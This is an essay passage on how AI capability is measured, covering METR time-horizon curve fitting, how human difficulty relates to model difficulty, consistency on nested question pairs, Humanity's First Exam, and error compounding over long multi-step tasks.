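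Completion times are noisy even among similar people. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR considers that figure very uncertain.

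### How failures on easy tasks change the horizon

In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depended on the fitted curve. It had just corrected a fitting mistake that made the curves too flat, which inflated recent models' 50% horizons. METR found that strong models' occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curves.

With a 12-hour horizon, the formula predicts 99.9% success on one-minute tasks if the slope is 1, and 98% if it is 0.6. The fitting method heavily penalises a curve for results that the curve predicts are very unlikely. A failure with a predicted chance of 1 in 1,000 adds more than twice the penalty of one with a predicted chance of 1 in 20. A few failures on one-minute tasks can therefore flatten the whole curve, including the part for tasks lasting many hours.

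To show the effect, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This made the model's results strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. These changes imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. A steeper curve stays high for longer and then drops faster. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results constrain the far end of the curve.

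*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* offers the explanation that SWAA tasks may separate models less sharply than HCAST tasks, so a single fitted slope falls between the two. Changing the short failures to successes would then let the curve follow the steeper HCAST pattern. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because METR found that leaving out the SWAA tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%. Failures on HCAST tasks that take a few minutes probably also contribute.

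Either way, results on simple tasks can change an estimate for complex ones without any new evidence about the complex ones. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by three hours entirely because of the assumption that one curve describes tasks of every length.

METR also tried other curves, testing each by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on that family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. With a shared slope, the curves of two models never cross, so the model with the longer horizon has the higher predicted success rate at every task length. On this suite, a single number per model therefore describes success on short and long tasks at least as well as two numbers do.

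That result is about average success at a given task length, and success on individual tasks varies much more. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time doesn't explain most of these differences, because the tasks all take people a similar amount of time.

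For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices of curve changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The section on research work covers METR's results from November 2026.

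### Does human time match difficulty for models?

METR's method assumes tasks that take people longer are harder for models. Liu and colleagues tested this by estimating difficulty from models' results alone, fitting the two-parameter IRT model to results from METR's original 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. They then compared the estimated difficulties of METR's tasks with the time people had needed.

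Difficulty rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of the time humans took, which accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty (R² = 0.81). Each unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much time, so a one-hour task is about five units harder than a one-minute task.

A logarithmic relationship between difficulty and the time people need is plausible. The essay on AI measurement suggests that this time grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for people, and it notes that studies of human response times fit this pattern. If so, going from one minute to two is as large a step in difficulty as going from one hour to two. A model's time horizon can then keep doubling while its ability rises by the same amount each time.

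Liu and colleagues used the line to predict human times for other benchmarks. On the Cybench challenges that at least one model had solved, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the time taken by the first human team to succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched people's rough time categories better than direct estimates by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did. The relationship between human time and model difficulty therefore also holds on tasks that weren't used to draw the line.

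The R² of 0.81 is partly due to the range of METR's tasks, which run from one second to 30 hours, a more than 100,000-fold difference. Almost any sensible measure of difficulty would rank a 30-hour project above a one-second choice between file names. If the scatter around the line stayed the same but the tasks covered half the range on the logarithmic scale, R² would fall to about 0.52. With a third of the range, it would be about 0.32. On Cybench, the R² between predicted and actual times was 0.45. Human time is therefore a good way to predict whether a model will find one task harder than another when one takes minutes and the other takes days, but it is less useful for comparing two two-hour tasks.

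### Exam questions, puzzles and grading

Exams offer a more demanding comparison, because their questions cover a narrower range and large numbers of students have often answered them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from four tests with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers to estimate how difficult each question was for the models, then compared this with the student ratings using a rank correlation, which considers only the order of the questions.

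The correlation was only 0.13 for the United States medical licensing exam and 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. It was about 0.3 for the other two tests, which covered English reading and writing. The medical figure is low because at least 90% of the models correctly answered each of 76% of the questions, leaving little variation for estimating difficulty. The SAT ratings have only three levels, which also limits how high the correlation can be.

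On these exams, most models correctly answered nearly all the questions that were easy for students, and many that were hard for students. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were easy for nearly all models. For SAT mathematics, the share was 32%. Of the third of questions that were easiest for students, most models failed between 0 and 1.3%, depending on the test.

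An earlier study, *GAOKAO-Eval* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2024), emphasised the mismatch. It tested models of that time on China's college entrance exam, using papers that became public only after the open models in the study were released. Teachers graded the written answers. A Rasch curve fitted the scores very badly, with an R² of −0.23, which means that predicting the average score for every question would have been more accurate than the curve. Scores also varied widely between questions of similar difficulty.

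Lei and colleagues based the difficulty ratings in GAOKAO-Eval on human annotations combined with comparisons made by language models, not on students' results. The ratings predicted the models' scores poorly, but this cannot show how closely difficulty for the models matched difficulty for students. The models date from 2024 or before, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and vocabulary, difficulty labels from human experts only partly matched model accuracy. Median accuracy was 58% on questions labelled easy, 50% on medium and 54% on hard. Accuracy fell as labelled difficulty rose for questions on sentence structure, but some hard questions on word structure were easier for models than medium ones.

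The labels matched models' results better on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, estimated the problems' difficulty from the results of 140 models. The median difficulty generally rose from level to level, with exceptions such as level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra, and the estimates were more spread out at the higher levels. A level-5 problem is therefore usually harder for models than a level-1 problem, but the levels are less useful for telling which of two particular problems is harder.

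A November 2026 experiment shows how the relationship looks for weak and strong models. Van Noord and Voors (2026), in *The Shared Word*, wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different meanings of one word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession all lead to *advocaat*. Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three solved them:

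| Model | No one | One person | Two people | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Human results are a useful guide to difficulty for the middle two models. Mistral 7B solves so few puzzles that there is barely a pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol does better on puzzles that more people solved, but it also solves nearly three quarters of the puzzles that none of the three people solved. Three human answers per puzzle are also a rough measure of difficulty. If 30% of Dutch speakers could solve a puzzle, there would be a 34% chance that none of three did. Some puzzles in the "no one" column are therefore probably not very hard for people.

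Grading is the one area in which a large analysis found no relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies in which language models graded schoolchildren's short answers. It measured human difficulty by how much trained graders disagreed with one another on a question. This did not predict how well models agreed with the graders, with an estimated effect of 0.00. Some of the questions on which human graders agreed most were among the hardest for models.

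The result is weaker than one might expect from the number 890, because all the studies used the same ten questions. The 95% interval, −0.27 to 0.28, is consistent with a modest positive or negative relationship. Vague marking instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement between graders. The study concerns how hard an answer is to grade, which may differ from how hard it is to write.

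### When the two agree

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models tend to match when the same features of a task cause trouble for both. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (Cui, Debelak and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using the results of 5,000 models. Problems in which one intermediate result feeds into the next were about 1.5 units harder on the Rasch scale than other problems. A model with a 90% chance of solving an ordinary problem would have about a 67% chance of solving one of these. Logic puzzles that required putting five or more things in order were about 1.4 units harder than others in the same set. Keeping track of many intermediate results is demanding for people too, so it is unsurprising that tasks with more dependent steps take people longer and are harder for models.

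Familiarity also affects difficulty for both people and models. In the Dutch puzzles, van Noord and Voors found that both did better when the answer was a common word. The correlation between word frequency and success was 0.34 for people and 0.45 for models.

Tasks rank differently in difficulty for people and models when they depend on something that only one of the two has in abundance. Medical students have to learn thousands of facts that probably appear many times in a model's training data. People have the advantage with the grids of zeros and the Korean syllable blocks described earlier, because they see the symbols directly, while a model has to recover them from chunks of text. Missing context also matters. Among tasks that take people the same time, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" ones, such as those in a changing environment. Human time measured in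 one field also may not carry over to another, since METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Some apparent difficulty comes from errors in the test. The largest effect that Cui and colleagues found in GSM8K came from wrong or contradictory answer keys. These affected only about 1% of the problems but made them 3.7 units harder, which would lower a 90% chance of success to 18%. A high difficulty value alone is not enough to distinguish a hard problem from one with a wrong answer key, because most models fail both. The two-parameter version of IRT can help because it also estimates discrimination, or how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, which is usually low for wrongly keyed items. An item that is easy for people but very hard for models is still worth checking by hand before anyone treats it as evidence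 of a gap in the models' abilities.

What counts as a hard-to-easy inconsistency also depends on how difficulty is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of the puzzles that no person solved but missed about 5% of those that everyone solved, so it sometimes solves puzzles that are harder for people while failing easier ones. Ranking the puzzles by models' own results would remove some of these inconsistencies, but partly by definition, because the "easy" puzzles would then be the ones most models solve. For example, a puzzle that every child solves and every model fails would be ranked as hard, so failing it would no longer count as inconsistent.

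## Do models that solve hard tasks also solve easier ones?

The word puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol missed were easy for people, but what is easy for people may not be easy for a model. Researchers can avoid this problem with pairs of questions in which the hard question requires everything that the easy one does. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 such pairs.

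### Pairs in which one question contains the other

One easy question in ConsisEval asks how many bedrooms John has if he owns two houses with three bedrooms each. The paired hard question adds that every bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. The natural way to solve it is to find the number of bedrooms, six, and then double it to get twelve windows. A solver could also start with the number of windows in one house, but that takes the same kind of multiplication.

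The easy questions come from existing benchmarks and consist of 298 three-step school mathematics problems, the 164 programming exercises of HumanEval, and 270 writing instructions, each with one requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each question. Human annotators then chose the best draft, checked that it still required everything the easy question did, and corrected it where necessary.

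ConsisEval's pairs are better evidence than questions that people have labelled easy and hard. If a model solves a question labelled hard and fails one labelled easy, the labels may be wrong for models, as they were for many medical exam questions. In a ConsisEval pair, the easy question should be easier for any solver. If a model finds the number of windows but fails the bedroom question, it probably doesn't lack the skill, because finding the number of windows requires the same kind of work.

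Yang and colleagues summarise the results with a consistency score. This is the chance that a model answers an easy question correctly, given that it has answered the hard partner correctly:

consistency score = [P(a₁)P(b₁) + … + P(a_N)P(b_N)] / [P(b₁) + … + P(b_N)]

Here N is the number of pairs, and P(aᵢ) and P(bᵢ) are the model's success rates on the easy and hard questions in pair i. The model answers the two questions in separate attempts, so multiplying the rates gives the chance of solving both.

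The consistency score is an average of the success rates on the easy questions, with more weight on pairs whose hard question the model often solves. Suppose a model solves the hard question 90% of the time and the easy one 100% of the time in one pair, and the hard question 10% of the time and the easy one 50% of the time in another. Its consistency score is (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 95%, although its unweighted average on the easy questions is 75%.

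The table shows the consistency scores of four of the 19 models, with their accuracy on the easy questions in brackets:

| Model | Code | Following instructions | Mathematics | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% (85.5%) | 91.8% (84.2%) | 96.8% (96.2%) | 92.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.5% (81.1%) | 93.4% (87.7%) | 96.6% (96.5%) | 91.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 74.7% (34.5%) | 81.0% (56.6%) | 83.7% (70.5%) | 79.8% |
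| Baichuan2 7B | 43.0% (12.4%) | 60.0% (29.9%) | 50.1% (28.4%) | 51.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average and Baichuan2 7B the lowest. After solving a hard question, GPT-4 Turbo would fail the easy question paired with it about one time in 13, and Baichuan2 7B about one time in two.

For every model and subject, the consistency score was higher than the accuracy on easy questions, so success on a hard question is evidence of success on its easier partner. The strength of that evidence varies a lot. Baichuan2's chance of solving an easy programming exercise was 12% overall, but 43% when it had solved the harder partner. For GPT-4 Turbo, the difference was less than 3 percentage points.

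GPT-4 Turbo's high score therefore comes mainly from its high accuracy. Yang and colleagues estimated that a model with the same accuracy on code could have scored up to 93.0% if it had also solved the easier versions of more of the hard problems it solved. GPT-4 Turbo's score was only about a third of the way from 85.5% to that limit, while Llama 2 70B's was 82% of the way up its own range. The limits are based on rules of thumb, but they show why an evaluator should compare a consistency score with the accuracy on easy questions before calling a model consistent.

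### What went wrong on the easy questions

Yang and colleagues examined several pairs of mathematics questions in which GPT-4 appeared to solve the hard question more often than the easy one. In one pair, GPT-4's solution called for the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday but used Thursday's time in the calculation. In others, GPT-4 misread the question, numbered the days from 1 instead of 0, or made an arithmetic mistake.

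Another cause was an unneeded fact in an easy question, which led GPT-4 to carry out an extra step after it had reached the correct answer. If the hard question in the pair uses that fact, only the easy question requires the solver to ignore it. The order of difficulty in such a pair is then less strict than it looks, which raises a doubt about the design.

The success rates for individual pairs are also rough estimates. To save money on commercial models, Yang and colleagues stopped repeating a question once they had made a minimum number of attempts and at least one was correct. Among hundreds of such estimates, some pairs will appear in the "wrong" order by chance.

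Contamination could push the scores in the other direction, because a model that has memorized the easy answers looks more consistent than it is. The easy questions were already public, and OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval had leaked into GPT-4's training data. All 19 models are from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are of historical interest, but the design still works for new models with new question pairs.

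### Easy on average, but never safe

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied several families of models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Questions that were easy for people were generally easy for the models too. But even for large models trained extensively to follow instructions, there was no range of easy questions where the models made no errors or where people reliably noticed the errors.

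These two findings are compatible. Accuracy can fall steadily as questions get harder and still be below 100% on the easiest ones. A user who sees a model solve hard problems may stop checking its answers to simple ones and miss the remaining errors.

Models can be "less reliable", as the title describes them, without having lost abilities. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the newer models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding a question. Suppose an old model answers 60% of questions correctly and declines the rest, while a new one answers 80% correctly and the rest wrongly. The new model solves more questions but also gives wrong answers, which the old one never did.

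In a separate document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by later models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problem still existed in late 2024, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the collection includes only failures.

### Do stronger models solve everything that weaker ones solve?

ConsisEval compares a single model's performance on two questions. Another approach is to compare two models on the same questions. If the questions form an ordered hierarchy, the stronger model should solve every question the weaker one solves, and some more.

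*A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the results of 112 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated what share of the weaker model's correct answers the stronger model got wrong. If stronger models solved every problem that weaker ones did, this share would always be zero. On two sets of mathematics problems, MathQA and GSM8K, it was well above zero for many pairs.

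Guessing can produce such a result even when the stronger model can solve every question that the weaker one can. MathQA questions are multiple-choice with five options. Suppose a weak model can solve 20% of the questions, a strong model can solve those and another 20%, and both guess the rest at random. The weak model answers 36% correctly, 20% by solving them and 16% by guessing. On 9.6% of all questions, the weak model guesses correctly and the strong one guesses wrongly. The strong model therefore misses more than a quarter of the questions that the weak model answers correctly.

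Yao and colleagues also fitted the two-parameter version of IRT to 3,000 questions and allowed the discrimination to take any value. For many questions it was close to zero, meaning that stronger models did no better than weaker ones, or negative, meaning that they did worse. The paper does not give the exact share. The fitted curves predicted that practically all models would be right, or practically all wrong, on 1,275 of the questions (42.5%), but the models were unanimous on only 80 (2.7%).

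That contrast may overstate the misfit. If every model has a 30% chance of passing a question, the best yes-or-no prediction is that all 112 will fail, yet about 34 will pass. Negative discrimination is stronger evidence against the hierarchy, but it can also result from a wrong answer key.

The best evidence against a single order of models comes from another part of the same study. Yao and colleagues developed JE-IRT, a version of IRT that represents each model and each question as a list of numbers instead of a single ability or difficulty. It computes a question's numbers from the wording, so it can make predictions about questions that it has not seen. They used it to pick the model most likely to answer each new question:

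| How the model is chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always the model with the best overall average | 55.6% |
| The best model on each benchmark | 62.0% |
| JE-IRT's choice for each question | 65.2% |

Switching to weaker models for some questions added almost 10 points to the best model's score on unseen questions. This would not be possible if the best model were ahead on every question apart from random luck, so weaker models must have predictable advantages on some of them. This is unsurprising because the group includes models specialised in mathematics or code.

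Some of these advantages may reflect scoring more than ability. The 112 models averaged only about 4% on ASDiv, a set of elementary-school word problems. Scores that low are probably due to the required answer format rather than the arithmetic. If so, a model that happens to use the expected format would beat much stronger models that don't.

### Humanity's First Exam

Current models still fail some tasks that most people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by Google DeepMind, measures how often this happens. In one task, a model has to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and in another, list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

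The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt, called the seed, and three variants that change names, order or layout but require the same skill. Kelly and colleagues gave every model six attempts at each prompt, without tools. Their strictest measure multiplies the pass^4 scores of a family's four prompts, which gives the chance that a model succeeds in all of 16 attempts, four at each prompt.

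The table shows six of the 18 models:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

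The top five models succeeded on 96 to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Part of that drop occurs because the strictest measure gives a model 16 chances to fail instead of one. A few of the failures were refusals. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts, and its family score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0% without refusals and a few cut-off answers.

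Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers, and it labeled 73% of them as errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%), and many of the miscounts were close to the correct number. In a smaller group (8%), models gave the familiar answer to an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise, similar to the riddle failures described earlier.

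The concentration on pictures limits what the exam shows about the hierarchy. A model doesn't need to count mugs to prove a theorem, so failing at the first while succeeding at the second is not inconsistent, unlike failing the bedroom question while answering the windows question correctly. The tasks are "easier" only by human standards, and across 19 types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved.

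Four people attempted each seed in the final exam, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variants or on repeated attempts, so there is no human score to compare with the 85.8%. If people's errors were spread evenly and independently, they would succeed 16 times in a row only about 21% of the time. Real errors cluster on particular people and questions, so the true figure is probably higher.

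### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared widely on social media and wrote new prompts of the same kinds. They kept a prompt as a seed only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed it at least once in four attempts. They kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam therefore contains only simple tasks that models sometimes fail, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail simple tasks in general.

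An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose models have a 1% failure rate on 90% of possible simple questions and a 20% failure rate on the other 10%, which makes the average failure rate 2.9%. If five models attempt each question four times, at least one of the 20 attempts will fail on 18% of the questions in the first group and 99% of those in the second. The filter keeps only these questions, and their average failure rate is about 8%, nearly three times the original rate.

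Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after Kelly and colleagues had written the questions, so the questions weren't written to defeat those models. But newer models may share weaknesses with older ones, and Kelly and colleagues did use the tested models' answers in the final selection, both to help find flawed questions and to decide which variant to drop from each family. If they found no flaw in any variant, they dropped the one that models solved most often, which left the harder ones. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% on single attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra 97.8%, but the difference probably exaggerates the progress because GPT-5.5 was one of the models that the questions had to defeat.

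### Lacking an ability or applying it unreliably

A model that fails a simple task may lack the ability, or may have it but apply it unreliably. Repeated attempts help distinguish the two, because an unreliable model will sometimes succeed, while one that lacks the ability will succeed only by a lucky guess.

The consistency score alone cannot distinguish a model that occasionally fails any easy question from one that always fails certain easy questions. For example, suppose two hypothetical models solve every hard question 80% of the time. Model A solves each easy question on 92% of its attempts, while Model B always solves 92 out of 100 easy questions and never solves the other eight. Both have a consistency score of 92%. Model A fits the hierarchy because it is always more likely to solve the easy question than the hard one. Model B breaks the hierarchy in eight pairs, because it solves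 the hard question 80% of the time but never solves the easy one.

A small random error rate is enough to make a model sometimes solve a hard question and fail an easier one. Suppose a model solves every easy question on 99% of attempts and every hard one on 50%. In 1,000 pairs of one easy and one hard question, it will solve about 500 hard questions and fail the easy partner of about five of them. Those five pairs could be mistaken for evidence that the model is better at hard questions, although it was more likely to solve the easy question in every pair. Claude Opus 4.6's occasional failures on METR's short tasks could be errors of this kind.

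Standard IRT handles such errors badly, since it predicts near-certain success on any item far below a model's ability. An extended version adds a guessing rate c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

With d = 0.99, even the strongest model fails 1% of its attempts at the easiest items, and the order of difficulty stays intact.

Most failures by the best models on Humanity's First Exam were concentrated on a few prompts rather than random. If the top five models had failed at random, their average of 96.9% on single attempts would have given a family score of 0.969¹⁶, or about 60%. Their actual average was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of prompts at least once in four attempts and 97.5% every time, so it consistently failed about 2% of prompts and had mixed results on only 0.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent, solving 83.6% at least once and 52.6% every time.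 Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall in family scores to prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and half to prompts with mixed results.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because they succeed at least once in nearly every family. This standard is very lenient. It requires only one success in 16 attempts, on any of four prompts, so a model that always fails one picture and always solves another still meets it.

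The variants give better evidence of whether the models lacked a skill. A model that could not identify colours would fail all four prompts in a colour family. But failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing the others, and in most families where a leading model had any failure, only one prompt was a problem. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 in 324 for the other three prompts combined. The models evidently had the general skill but failed because of something specific to that picture or its wording. People tried only the seeds, so the variant may also have been harder for them.

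Extra reasoning also helps more on some kinds of task than others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at length instead of briefly, its family score on mathematical and symbolic tasks rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. It already had the ability but needed more reasoning to apply it reliably. On visual tasks, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, which suggests that the model had not extracted the necessary details from the picture and so had little information to reason about.

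Some failures were plainly slips. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model went wrong while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

Even six failures in six attempts do not prove that a model cannot do a task, because a model with a true success rate of 39% would fail six times in a row about 5% of the time. To show inability, an evaluator needs to run more attempts, reword the task and let the model reason at length.

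### What would disprove the hierarchy

When success is probabilistic, the ordered hierarchy means that a model's success rate on an easier task is never lower than its rate on a harder one. One well-established exception would disprove this strict claim. The hard task in that exception should contain the easy one, as in ConsisEval, because otherwise someone could argue that the "easy" task was never easier for models.

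The evaluator would then have to run both tasks many times with the same tools and the same amount of reasoning. With 20 attempts each, 18 successes on the hard task and 12 on the easy one could be luck, but 90 and 60 successes in 100 attempts each almost certainly aren't. Even if the two success rates were equal in all 732 ConsisEval pairs, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 37 of them, so the evaluator should repeat the test on the flagged pairs with fresh attempts. The answer key must also be right. If the result disappears when the questions are reworded, it may only show that one sentence was confusing. A program like those that write sorting or addition questions could produce hundreds of new nested pairs to test.

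GPT-4's reversed mathematics pairs come closest to this standard, but they rest on few attempts and were found by searching through many pairs. JE-IRT's success at choosing between models is firmer evidence, although it concerns how models rank across different subjects, not tasks that contain one another. For nested tasks, it is more useful to know how often reversals occur, because an evaluator who relies on simple tests can tolerate a reversal in one pair out of 500 but not in one out of ten.

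## Does success on single steps predict success on long tasks?

The question about the windows in John's houses needs only one more step than the question about the bedrooms. An agentic task can need hundreds of steps, and an error at any of them may spoil the result. A model that almost never fails at any given step can therefore fail most long tasks.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the whole task. The chance of getting all t steps right is then

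P(success) = pᵗ

To find the length of task that the model completes half the time, set pᵗ to 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

Each time the error rate falls by a factor of ten, the length of task a model can complete grows about tenfold. A short test can easily miss such a difference. On 100 single-step questions, a model with 99% accuracy and a model with 99.9% accuracy have a one-in-three chance of both getting full marks. On a task with 500 steps, the first model would succeed 0.7% of the time and the second 61%. An evaluator would need around 1,000 single-step questions to tell them apart reliably, since the first model would then make about ten errors and the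 second about one.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% barely changes a short benchmark's score, but it doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time, from 69 steps to 138.

### Adding recovery

Now suppose the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then ruins the task only if the model gets it wrong and also fails to repair it, so the accuracy per step is in effect

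1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time (p) and repairs 90% of its errors (r), the chance of an unrepaired error at each step is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. This has the same effect as 99.9% accuracy without repairs, and it raises the length of the task the model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

Single-step tests usually score only the first answer, so they don't measure r. Two models with the same score could differ tenfold on long tasks just because one of them checks its work. Recovery also depends on the task. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, while a model adding numbers without tools gets no such signal. The formula is optimistic because it ignores the extra steps that repairs take, and some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, may be impossible to undo.

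### A long task with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula's assumptions on a task where the model only has to carry out a given plan and needs no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If *apple* = 12, *chair* = −40 and *river* = 7 arrive in that order, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −21.

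In the first experiment, Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of several sizes had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. That is equivalent to a constant accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy on the first turn.

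Models were almost perfect at each part of the task on its own, looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly over time. It declined faster when they also had to look up the numbers. An evaluator who had only tested lookup and addition separately would have predicted near-perfect results on the combined task.

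### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so one wrong total did not make every later turn count as wrong. The conversation was getting longer, which can make models less accurate, but it was also accumulating the model's mistakes.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, stayed almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell for small and large models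 alike. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue text in the most plausible way, and the most plausible continuation of many wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning, in which one error makes the next more likely, violates the assumption that errors are independent. Telling models to check their earlier answers helped only sometimes, because the checks filled the context window and the models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better, but only because the latest total contains everything needed to continue.

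In this task, written reasoning kept earlier errors from lowering later accuracy. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one go. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words that a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. These are the results for four reasoning models, with the accuracy per step that the compounding formula implies:

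| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Each of these models would most likely complete 100 separate steps without an error, yet the longest task is 18 times as long as the shortest. The figures are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 50 samples for the most expensive models. The scores also date from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

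### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A well-known dispute in 2025 was about whether failures on long tasks are failures to reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size can be adjusted. The first was the Tower of Hanoi. In the second, Checkers Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In the third, River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. In the fourth, Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

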